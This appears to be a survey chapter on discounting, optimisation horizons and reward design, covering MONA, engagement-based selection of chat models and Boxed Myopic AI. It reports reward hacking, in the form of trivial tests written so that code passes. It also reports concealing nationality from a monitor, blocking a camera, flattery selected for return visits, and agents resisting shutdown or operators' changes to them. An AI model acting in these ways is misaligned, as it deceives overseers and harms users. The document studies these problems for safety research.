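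Theoretical work disagrees about where repeated retraining leads. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model users who choose among a model's outputs while their tastes drift towards what it produces. If the next version learns only from users' choices, an option with a large enough head start takes over completely, and tastes settle on it. Small advantages compound, so if an option's odds against a rival start even and rise by 10 per cent per round, they reach about 117 to 1 after 50 rounds. Mixing in enough outside data prevents a takeover, and the system then reaches the same outcome from any starting point. Without enough outside data, the option that was ahead early on wins, even if another would bring more reward later. Retraining can therefore change people's tastes without exploiting an incentive to do so.

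Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reaches a more reassuring result. One example concerns a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video. It promotes videos with high predictions, which makes people watch them more. If average watch time is the video's quality plus β times the current prediction, retraining gives

new prediction = (quality + β × old prediction)/(1 + δ)

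Here δ is a penalty on large predictions. With β = 2 and no penalty, the gap between two starting predictions doubles every round. With δ = 2, the gap shrinks by a third every round, and the prediction settles at the video's quality. Early biases can therefore fade even if the platform's influence is stronger than the effect of quality.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that influence is the same for every video. If it differs, the predictions need not be proportional to quality. For two equally good videos with β at 0.8 and 0.2 and no penalty, the predictions settle at 5 and 1.25 times the quality. The second assumption, which Hardt's model requires, is that part of the outcome is independent of the platform's predictions. That part may not exist if recommendations gradually change what people consider a good video, as in the model of Wei and colleagues.

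Experiments with language models suggest that runaway amplification is uncommon. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as sycophancy, superstition or contempt for people, and then repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' outputs. A trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials with generated documents, and those models generally became less coherent. Traits grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent replies to those of the original model. Restarting from the original model in each round mostly stopped the growth.

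The restart keeps only the training data, whereas continued training also keeps the model's internal settings, as population-based training does when it copies learners. Regular restarts might therefore also weaken a company's outer loop, but this is an extrapolation. Roe and colleagues assumed that users would always prefer the newer replies, and no real users took part.

### Choosing models by engagement

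The Meta chat models described earlier came from a process with two loops. In the reinforcement-learning stage, Nie and colleagues optimised only the next reply in a fixed conversation, which corresponds to γ = 0. They then compared each new model with the current one in a seven-day test on randomly chosen users. One of the test's two main measures was the number of days a user was active. A reply on Monday that brings someone back on Thursday improves the test result, even though the training reward does not include the return visit.

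Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch did better than the model they were compared with. Over the whole project, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45 to 60 per cent. But these gains are not evidence that selection revealed a hidden incentive, because the inner loop already rewarded engaging replies and nobody measured whether users' preferences had changed. Selection was also much weaker than in the game, which had hundreds of learners and a selection every few steps. The project had eight releases in about nine months.

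The weekly test also revealed a failure in the inner loop. The reward model, which predicts people's preferences, scored version 12's replies above the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on user conversations, but users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent in the test. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and then aimed to keep its win rates below 65 per cent. An outer loop that measures later results can therefore catch some reward hacking, though it may encourage other kinds.

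OpenAI also considered return visits when it chose the flattering April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers made many versions and tested the best few on users. One, known as HH, stood out partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter users and keep them talking, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) confirms that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and describes their return as a sign that the product is useful.

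The selection of HH is the clearest public example of return visits helping an unwanted model win. However, the update's training had already rewarded users' thumbs-up ratings, so the example does not show that selection created the problem. Repeated selection for return visits might make users dependent on a chatbot even if the training reward did not already favour dependence, but this is conjecture. A company could test it by selecting one series of models with data on return visits and another without, then comparing how much users rely on each. It could also try a form of context swapping by moving users between candidate models every day, so that no candidate would benefit from habits it had created.

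### Notes an agent writes and later reads

Some agents carry results from one task to the next without being retrained, by storing notes on past tasks and consulting them later. If an agent keeps the strategies that went with high ratings, its notes act as an outer loop that preserves whatever worked.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested agents built on language models with this kind of memory. The agents sometimes exploited simple shortcuts that had coincided with past success, which the paper calls "deployment-time reward hacking". In one set of tests, unsafe behaviour appeared only when the models had the memory. Some of the tests used memories that researchers had written by hand. These tests help identify the mechanism but are weaker evidence of how often agents write such notes themselves. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes the same problem and evaluates it in settings that include sales,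 medicine and finance. OpenAI has also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made flattery worse, though it has no evidence that memory does so broadly.

The shortcuts in these tests brought success on the current task, so they are not evidence that agents sacrifice reward to make later users easier to please. Notes could lead an agent to do this through the same error as in Q-learning. Suppose an agent spends extra effort every month on making customers dependent on it, and this month's ratings are high because of last month's effort. The agent may write in its notes that its current behavior caused the high ratings, and so continue it, even if it considers only the current rating in each decision. This is conjecture, and testing it would require following the same agent and the same customers over many tasks.

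## Rewards that already contain a forecast, and the MONA method

A customer may rate financial advice highly today because they expect it to pay off in retirement. If an agent learns from this rating, its current reward depends on the customer's forecast of outcomes decades away, even at γ = 0. In such cases, γ alone is a poor guide to how distant the outcomes are that the agent's behaviour is optimised for. Similarly, an investor who plans to sell a share soon still has reason to consider the company's long-term profits, because other investors' expectations of those profits affect the sale price.

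Fisher's perpetuity pays $50 a year forever and is worth $1,000 at 5 per cent. An investor who plans to hold it for only one year will collect $50 and then sell it for $1,000, because the buyer will receive the same endless stream of payments. Together, the two amounts are worth (50 + 1,000)/1.05 = $1,000 today, the same as the perpetuity is worth to someone who keeps it forever. About $952 of that comes from the resale. *Derivation of the DDM* notes that a one-year investor's expected return depends mostly on the price expected in a year's time.

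Suppose news arrives that the payments will stop after the twentieth. A year from now, a buyer will pay only about $604 for the 19 payments that remain, so the perpetuity is worth about $623 today. The investor has lost $377 because of payments at least 21 years away, which the investor never planned to collect.

The formula for a holding period of n years, given by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, is

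V = D₁/(1+r) + D₂/(1+r)² + … + Dₙ/(1+r)ⁿ + Pₙ/(1+r)ⁿ

Here D₁ to Dₙ are the dividends and Pₙ is the resale price. If that price equals the present value of all later dividends, V is the same for every n.

A one-year owner will therefore support slow projects. Suppose a project would cut next year's payment from $50 to $40 and raise every later payment to $55. The resale price would rise to $1,100, and the owner would end the year with $1,140 instead of $1,050. Even a very impatient owner would support the project, because the payment and the resale money arrive on the same day and a low personal discount factor shrinks both equally. But because the resale price depends on what buyers expect, true or not, the owner would do better still by keeping the full $50 and falsely persuading buyers that later payments will be $55, for a total of $1,150.

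### A one-step agent that chooses like a patient one

The same substitution works in reinforcement learning. Let V(s) be the highest expected return that a patient agent with discount factor γ₀ can earn from state s. At each step, this agent does best by choosing the action with the highest expected value of

R + γ₀V(next state)

where R is the immediate reward. Now suppose a designer sets γ to 0 for a second agent, but pays it R + γ₀V(next state) as its reward. The second agent maximises the same quantity at every step, so it chooses the same actions, apart from ties.

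In the earlier recommender example, the program gives up 1 unit of reward now to gain 0.2 at every later step. With γ = 0 and the plain reward, this manipulation is worth −1. If the reward includes a correct forecast that discounts future reward by γ₀ = 0.95, making the user more dependent raises the value of the next state by 0.2/0.05 = 4. The manipulative step then earns −1 + 0.95 × 4 = 2.8, and the agent takes it. With γ₀ = 0.8, the step earns −0.2, and the agent does not manipulate. The break-even discount factor is still 0.83, but it now applies to γ₀ instead of γ.

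How far-sighted an agent is therefore depends partly on how its reward is produced. Spotify, for example, predicts how strong a listening habit a user will form. A recommender that chose each item by that prediction would in effect look months ahead, even though it optimised one choice at a time.

### Paying a patient agent for forecasts

If an agent receives a forecast as reward and also has a high γ, it counts the same future more than once. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the consequences in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are means to something else. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables will cook more of them when it should look for healthier ice cream.

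Their main example has three states. In the common state, the agent earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay put or move on to the terminal goal, which brings a large reward M and then returns it to the common state. The best policy always tries to move. In an extended version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues show that this policy earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.97.

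They define a state's value as the expected total reward above this average under the best policy, starting from that state. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 97.1 and the terminal goal about 99.0. The two goals have nearly the same value because the instrumental goal is only one step from the terminal one, but the agent can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely.

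Suppose the designer's reward is a blend of 97 per cent true reward and 3 per cent value. Staying at the instrumental goal gives about 1.94 per step, while going round the full cycle gives about 1.00. A patient agent therefore stays forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. With these values of M and ε, the agent prefers to stay once value makes up slightly more than 2 per cent of the blend. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to this outcome if M is large enough and ε small enough.

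Their agents maximise long-run average reward, whereas an agent with γ = 0 reacts quite differently to the same forecasts. The table gives the average true reward for agents that start in the common state and receive a reward for each state they move into.

| Agent | Paid the true reward | Paid the value of the state |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0 (never leaves the common state) | 0.97 (follows the best policy) |
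| Maximises long-run average reward | 0.97 (follows the best policy) | −1 (stays at the instrumental goal) |

With forecasts as reward, the agent with γ = 0 moves on from the instrumental goal because 99.0 is more than 97.1. A slightly more patient agent also considers the next step, when it would receive 0 in the common state if it had moved on, or another 97.1 if it had stayed. It therefore stays once γ exceeds about 0.02, so cutting γ from 0.99 to 0.5 would not help in this example. If a reward consists of forecasts, the agent has to optimise one step at a time.

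A designer can mix value into a reward by accident. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between two short pieces of behaviour. The usual method assumes that people compare only the rewards within each piece. But *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) points out that a person who sees one robot walk towards a treasure and another walk away will probably prefer the first, even if neither reaches it. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting state and take the future into account, the standard method learns the value function instead of the reward. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, an agent trained with this function as its reward gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01.

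They also describe a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward model. To finish the level, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The reward model gave high scores for climbing the ladder, and the agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues' example of a hypothetical AI therapist is closer to manipulation. In treatment for obsessive compulsive disorder, patients are often asked to resist a compulsion for a minute, and then for longer and longer periods. A reward model trained on therapists' transcripts may reward each short success, but a cured patient stops coming and brings no more reward. A farsighted agent could then get the most reward by repeating the easy exercise and never curing anyone. Through a similar error, an agent that earns reward for each step towards shutdown,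 and can keep taking such steps, could avoid shutting down when its designer wants it to.

The theorem about small blends covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. They concede that real reward models are unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value.

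A patient agent's reward can safely include forecasts if it counts only changes in them. Marklund and colleagues cite a method of this kind that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999. In the undiscounted case, moving from the instrumental goal to the terminal goal would add 99.0 − 97.1 to the reward, returning to the common state would subtract 99.0, and staying put would add nothing. These adjustments cancel over a full cycle, so they do not change which policy is best. Van Roy describes another remedy, learning reward and value as separate functions from people's choices.

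### The MONA objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine γ = 0 with forecasts on purpose. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and most of the team worked at Google DeepMind. They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward for unwanted behaviour through several actions that only work together. The agent chooses each action to maximise

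R + A

where R is the immediate reward and A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person or another AI system, but has to make the estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Farquhar and colleagues prove, using the substitution given earlier, that MONA produces the best far-sighted policy if the approval is the true value of the next state under the best policy. They present this as evidence that a short-sighted objective need not make an agent less capable. But it also means that perfect forecasts of a flawed reward would bring back every trick a patient agent would find. MONA's protection comes from the difference between what an overseer expects to raise the reward and what actually would.

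In the recommender example, the manipulative step reduces the agent's immediate reward by 1. The agent declines the step if the overseer sees no benefit in showing less popular videos, which makes A 0, or recognizes the manipulation and objects, which makes A negative. The agent accepts only if the overseer expects enough later benefit to set A above 1. A plain γ of 0 would also have stopped this scheme, but it would have stopped every useful investment too. With MONA, the overseer can approve useful investments so that the agent still makes them.

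In a post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish between foresight that comes from the reward and foresight that comes from optimisation. In ordinary training, the agent discovers which early actions lead to high reward later, including actions no person would have thought of. In MONA, an early action earns extra reward only if the overseer thinks it will be useful.

An agent trained this way can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action is the value of taking it and then letting an expert take over. The agent picks the action with the highest value, so Farquhar and colleagues prove that its policy is at least as good as the expert's, whereas a perfect imitation of the expert would only match it.

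### What Theorem 3.1 rules out

Farquhar and colleagues make the safety argument with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show which variables affect which. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if a chain of arrows runs from its action through that variable to something in its objective. In ordinary training, the action affects the next state and, through it, all later states. Each of these states affects a reward in the objective, so the agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards.

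In MONA, the agent's objective includes only the current reward and the current approval. Theorem 3.1 states that the agent has a control incentive over the immediate reward, the approval and the state its action produces, but not over any later state or reward. Even if the agent knows how to prepare a trick for later, the objective gives it no reason to do so.

The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think that an action will turn out well, much as an owner who plans to sell gains when buyers expect the asset to do well. Letting the agent explain its actions can help the overseer judge unfamiliar plans, but it also gives the agent another way to mislead.

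Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they expect deception within one step to be easier to detect and less harmful. A single action leaves fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation, and the designer can keep steps small. This is plausible for an agent that clicks through web pages, but the experiments on flattery show that a single reply can do harm. The designer therefore needs another defence within each step.

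In the discussion of the post, a reader asked whether the method would produce actions that impress the overseer but achieve nothing. One of the developers answered with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but would then see where the agent had ended up and approve going back, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. The developer was assuming a fairly weak agent, and the answer is less convincing for an agent that can mislead its overseer at every step.

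The theorem also depends on the diagram being complete. If a company trained several models with MONA and kept the one with the best results after a year, this selection would add a path from today's actions to later rewards. The theorem also covers only the training objective, not the goals a trained model will have, and Richard Ngo bases his objections to short-sighted training on this distinction.

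### Tests with language models

In their experiments with language models, Farquhar and colleagues gave MONA and ordinary training the same rewards. The only difference was whether a later reward could reinforce an earlier action, so the experiments directly compare γ = 0 with a long horizon. The experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from Google, on two-step tasks.

In the programming task, the model first wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of these tests that the code passed, with a small penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer. This left room for improvement but may have affected how the model learned.

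After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training had learned to make the tests trivial. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Later its code just returned a constant. The model earned high measured reward but did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model earned less measured reward but solved more problems correctly. Both patterns held across ten runs of each method.

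The break-even formula shows why a low discount factor would be less reliable here than γ = 0. Trivial tests are valid and correct, so the model gives up almost no reward by writing them (c is about 0), and the scheme is worthwhile at any γ above 0. At γ = 0 the model has no reason to make its later task easier, but it also gets no extra reward for writing thorough tests. The MONA model's more varied tests probably came partly from habits it had before training.

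The other task used made-up loan applications. The model first summarised an application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality helped predict the right answer, but a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. With ordinary training, the model learned to let nationality influence its decisions without triggering the monitor. Changing only the nationality in the applications sharply reduced this model's accuracy. It hardly affected the accuracy of the MONA model, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

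The monitor's penalty did not cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the outcome was much the same. They think the model tended to avoid such mentions before this training.

In another environment, the two methods led to the same behaviour. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was sure to value the item more highly than the other in half of them. The researchers expected agents trained on the whole series to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the learning set-up, which had to handle long episodes and two agents learning at once. The result shows that a long horizon does not always lead to the scheme a researcher expects, but it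 is not evidence against MONA.

### The gridworld and the sweep over horizons

The remaining experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the designer expects the agent to deliver one box. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then deliver both. An undiscounted agent would take up to 100 extra steps to deliver a second box, and an episode lasts only 50 steps.

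The researchers calculated the approval as the value of each position under a policy that delivers one box, and in some runs they added random noise. They then varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps over which the agent maximises reward, from one step to the whole episode.

- With perfect approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended. Blocking the camera became more common as the horizon grew.
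- With noisy approval, agents with very short horizons often failed to deliver any box. Even with a lot of noise, some longer horizon gave good performance without blocking.
- With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task. But at a horizon of one step, it blocked the camera less often than an agent with very noisy approval.
- When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it could have a longer horizon before it began to do so.

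The last result matches the earlier prediction that a shorter horizon removes the slowest schemes first. It has limited practical use because a designer rarely knows how many steps the quickest harmful scheme would take.

These agents calculated their policies exactly. The researchers found the same contrast with PPO, the learning algorithm used in the recommender experiments, in ten runs of each method. They also started PPO from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed that behavior in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. A method that only kept agents from discovering the trick could not have done this.

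The perfect approval in this experiment came from a policy that already behaved as the designer wanted. Real overseers of difficult tasks will not have such a policy to consult. The noisy runs partly address this problem, but random noise differs from an overseer's consistent errors, which an agent could learn to exploit.

### Approval based on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's forecasts in the loan task by checking what happened. After the model wrote its summary, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the summary's approval depended on whether that decision was correct. Multi-step reward hacking returned, and the model learned to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality without either of them mentioning it.

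Because a separate copy made the decision, the model could not coordinate with its later self. But the reward for its first action now depended on the final result, so it had a reason to influence whoever acted next. When approval depends on outcomes, the objective is close to R + γ₀V again, and the agent behaves like a patient one even though γ is still 0.

This conflicts with the delayed ratings that Liang and colleagues tested on shoppers, which also reward any scheme that raises the later rating. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep outcomes out of the reward and to deal with deception inside a single step by other means, such as AI assistance for overseers. For a shopping assistant with little power over what customers eventually learn, the later rating may well be the better choice.

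Some methods fall between pure prediction and full replay. The table lists them from safest to least safe, as Farquhar and colleagues rank them.

| How the overseer decides on approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves actions that would help | Excludes plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The overseer may misjudge the action |
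| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a trick to succeed and not mention that it is a trick |
| Finishes the task from that point, in a simulator or in reality, and looks at the result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a trick |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | With an accurate simulator, the incentives are those of ordinary training |
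| Lets the AI finish the task in reality and uses the reward it earns | Identical to ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right one in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. Prediction markets, where people bet on an event and the price serves as a forecast, show why more accurate forecasts can be less safe. Traders who noticed that a loan summary secretly conveyed nationality would expect a correct decision and bid the price up. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the price was high. Share prices likewise rise with expected profits, even when those profits come from undiscovered fraud.

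The overseer can consider some consequences. For an agent that uses a computer, one of the developers recommends showing the overseer the screen right after each action, which would prevent many simple mistakes. The danger grows as the approval reflects more of what happens later.

### Optimising over several steps

A designer can also let the agent plan a few steps ahead and leave the rest to the overseer. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia, M is the number of steps over which the agent optimises. For M = 3, the objective is

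R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + A

where A is now the approval for what comes after the third step. The formula has the same form as the value of a share that an investor plans to sell after three years, with the approval in place of the resale price. At M = 1 it is ordinary MONA, and when M covers the whole episode it is ordinary training.

Unlike a low discount factor, M-step optimisation can keep nearby rewards at nearly full weight and drop the rest. But later rewards can still influence the agent indirectly. If M is 3, the agent chooses its first action for the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3. That choice depends on what it will do at step 3, which in turn depends on the rewards at steps 4 and 5. Farquhar and colleagues expect this influence to be milder than full planning, but admit that it is hard to predict.

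A longer horizon does not guarantee higher reward. In one of their small examples, an agent that looks one step ahead takes the better path by luck and earns a total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. For the same reason, they cannot prove that an M-step agent will never carry out a scheme longer than M steps. It might take the first steps because they bring immediate reward, and then find the rest within its horizon. They consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for long schemes, since harmful schemes that look good from start to finish should be hard to find by accident.

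The length of a step matters as much as M. If one step is an entire research project, an agent can do a great deal of harm within it, and the overseer has to judge the whole project at once. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately. The step must also be much shorter than the agent would need to do unacceptable damage, and this limit gets tighter and harder to estimate as agents become more capable.

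MONA also gives up some good plans that overseers do not recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it low approval. Rejecting the move would have had no benefit, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Where the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, a plan that nobody understands may be brilliant, or it may exploit an error in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues thought better monitoring was enough for the systems of early 2025, so they did not recommend MONA for them. They saw it as preparation for systems whose reward hacking people could no longer detect, and for cases in which even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

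### A reproduction with learned approval

There is still little independent evidence on MONA. Heath (2026) repackaged the gridworld code in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* and tested approval from a program trained on examples. One classifier estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it would lead to blocking the camera. The agent's reward was the difference between the two.

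| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, so they confirm what those data contain but do not independently replicate the training. The last row comes from a new run, but that run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath ran most settings only once.

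The zero in the last row is therefore weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails to deliver even one box has little chance to block the camera and deliver two. Heath acknowledges this and concludes that the next problem is to build learned approval that is informative enough to make the agent useful. The classifiers' training examples also identified which behaviour was reward hacking, which is information MONA is supposed to work without. A stricter test would train the approval on the judgments of overseers who did not know about the camera trick, and would run long enough for the agent to master the task.

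## Fixed cutoffs, sealed episodes and what a short horizon costs

Under discounting, a large enough reward can justify an early sacrifice no matter how far away the reward is. A fixed cutoff, like the one in M-step optimisation, prevents this by counting every reward within a set number of steps in full and giving all later rewards zero weight.

A cutoff and a discount factor with the same nominal horizon can rank the same plans in opposite order. Suppose two plans each give a reward of −1 now. One then gives a reward of 2 after nine steps, and the other gives a reward of 10 after 20 steps. A ten-step cutoff counts the current reward and the next nine.

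| Plan | Present value at γ = 0.9 | Value with a ten-step cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 now, receive 2 after nine steps | −0.23 | +1 |
| Pay 1 now, receive 10 after 20 steps | +0.22 | −1 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 accepts only the slow plan, while an agent with the cutoff accepts only the quick one. If both plans are manipulative, each rule prevents only one of them.

A fixed cutoff excludes very slow schemes better than discounting does. In the earlier example, manipulation loses 1 at first and then gains 0.2 per step, so the gains take five steps to make up the loss. If they start k steps after the loss, the scheme breaks even at a cutoff of k + 5 steps. With a delay of 100 steps, it breaks even at a cutoff of 105 steps, but under discounting it does so at an effective horizon of only 46. A designer who wants the agent to plan 50 steps ahead could therefore use a 50-step cutoff and exclude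 this scheme, however large its gains. With γ = 0.98, which also gives an effective horizon of 50 steps, the scheme still has a present value of +0.33.

But a cutoff also makes the agent ignore any penalty that comes after it. In the earlier example, where the penalty for a lie comes ten steps later, lying is not worthwhile for an agent with γ = 0.9, but an agent with a ten-step cutoff never counts the penalty.

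### Moving cutoffs and fixed end dates

A designer can fix the cutoff at a particular date or let it move forward so that the agent always looks the same number of steps ahead. A moving cutoff can make the agent's plans inconsistent. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows this with an example in which an agent can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows with waiting, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. An agent that considers only the current step and the next sees 1/2 now and 2/3 at the next step, so it plans to wait one step. At the next step it sees 2/3 and 3/4, so it waits again, and it continues this way without ever collecting the reward. An agent with γ = 0.9 and no cutoff takes the 3/4 at the third step, because further waiting would reduce the present value.

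Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment only if its later discount weights are proportional to its original ones. Among rules that depend only on how far away a reward is, only discounting by a constant γ meets this condition. They add that serious inconsistency seems rare in game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

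A fixed end date also meets the condition, which is why *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its agents a fixed lifetime. The agent's horizon then shrinks as the end approaches, which affects when it has reason to misbehave. In a ten-step episode, the manipulation that loses the agent 1 immediately and gains it 0.2 at every later step is worthwhile only in the first four steps. Lying, however, becomes attractive at the end. In the earlier repeated game, where the user trusts the assistant until its first lie, the assistant earns 30 by being honest for all ten steps and 32 by lying only at the tenth.

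### Changing the discount factor during operation

Operators might plan to lower γ if a system starts to behave badly, but this can make the agent's plans inconsistent over time, which a constant γ would not. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) describes a choice between a reward of 100 at step 3 and a reward of 110 at step 4. Waiting for the larger reward is better if γ is above 100/110, or about 0.91, whether the agent chooses at step 0 or step 1. With γ = 0.95 at step 0, the larger reward is worth 89.6 and the smaller one 85.7, so the agent plans to wait. If γ then drops to 0.75 at step 1, the larger reward is worth 46.4 and the smaller one 56.3, so the agent abandons its plan.

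An agent that expects the drop has a reason to restrict its later choices. At step 0, it would give up to 3.9 in immediate reward to make the decision to wait irreversible. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that knows it will soon become short-sighted may gain by giving up reward to commit itself in this way.

The incentive can also arise when γ rises. In another of Gan and colleagues' examples, an agent has γ = 0.1 at the first step and 0.8 from then on. If γ stayed at 0.1, the agent would remain where it is. But it expects its more patient later self to accept a reward of 0 at the next step for later gains, so it moves at once to a state that its later self will not want to leave, where it receives a reward of 3 at every step.

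The manipulation risk from changing γ comes mainly from lowering it. At γ = 0.99, the scheme that loses 1 unit of reward now and gains 0.2 per step from the next step onwards is worth 18.8, while at γ = 0.5 it is worth −0.8. An agent that expects operators to lower its γ from 0.99 to 0.5 does best to start the scheme beforehand, set up something that will continue it automatically, or stop the operators from changing γ. The last option resembles interfering with the shutdown button in Thornley's theorem. An agent at γ = 0 has no such incentive, because it gives later rewards no weight. Starting with a low γ and raising it is therefore safer than starting with a high γ and planning to lower it.

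All this assumes that the agent foresees the change in γ. An agent that doesn't will switch plans when the change comes. Even with foresight, finding the best response to all its later selves can be very hard. Gan and colleagues prove that the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case, whereas a constant γ keeps it manageable. Lattimore and Hutter prove that nearly consistent discount weights lead to only small losses, so small changes matter little.

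### Boxed Myopic AI

A cutoff limits how long a scheme can take, but a capable agent connected to the outside world might complete a harmful one very quickly. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) add a physical barrier. Their design, Boxed Myopic AI, is meant to stop an advanced agent from seeking power over people as a way to control its own reward.

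The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent maximises the total reward for the current episode and gives later episodes no weight. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives 0 for the remaining steps. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and the door locks again.

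The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then its rewards for the episode are final, so power outside can't increase them. A short horizon alone does not guarantee this. An agent with internet access and a one-hour cutoff could still pay someone to tamper with its reward within the hour. The box blocks that route however quickly the tampering could be done, so the designer can make episodes long and leave their rewards undiscounted. Inside the room, however, the agent still has reasons to influence the operator, such as to keep the operator from leaving early.

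Cohen and colleagues address two remaining gaps in this argument. First, the agent has to learn how the world works, and may initially believe that outside events can affect its rewards. Second, it might conclude that its true reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, past data fit this belief as well as the correct one. An agent that held this belief would have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later altered the memory.

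Their solution makes the agent favour world models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs ℓ units of memory for this gets an initial weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra units reduce the weight by a factor of about 1,000. Memory use between episodes is not penalised, so the agent can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and update its picture afterwards. Tracking outside events during the episode would use extra memory, so models in which those events affect the current rewards should get less weight.

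In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter give a safety theorem, Eventual Benignity, about the model the agent ranks as most probable. A model is benign if the reward it predicts corresponds to something in the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. As β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent's top-ranked model is benign in every episode after some point. They describe this as the agent learning that intervening in the outside world will not affect its reward.

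The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Prior Support: the agent's initial hypotheses include the true environment and the true policy of a human mentor, who sometimes chooses the agent's actions for a whole episode.
- Space Requirements: any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model does.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

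The Space Requirements assumption is plausible, since simulating a room and the world around it should take more memory than simulating the room alone, but there is little evidence for it. Cohen and colleagues found that among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger simulated environments used more memory. This supports the general idea but not the precise claim about accurate models that the theorem requires.

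The theorem also doesn't specify when the agent becomes safe. Until then, the only support for its safety is an informal argument that it will soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. No one could build the agent as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. The proof that it eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor therefore shows only that the design could be highly capable in principle.

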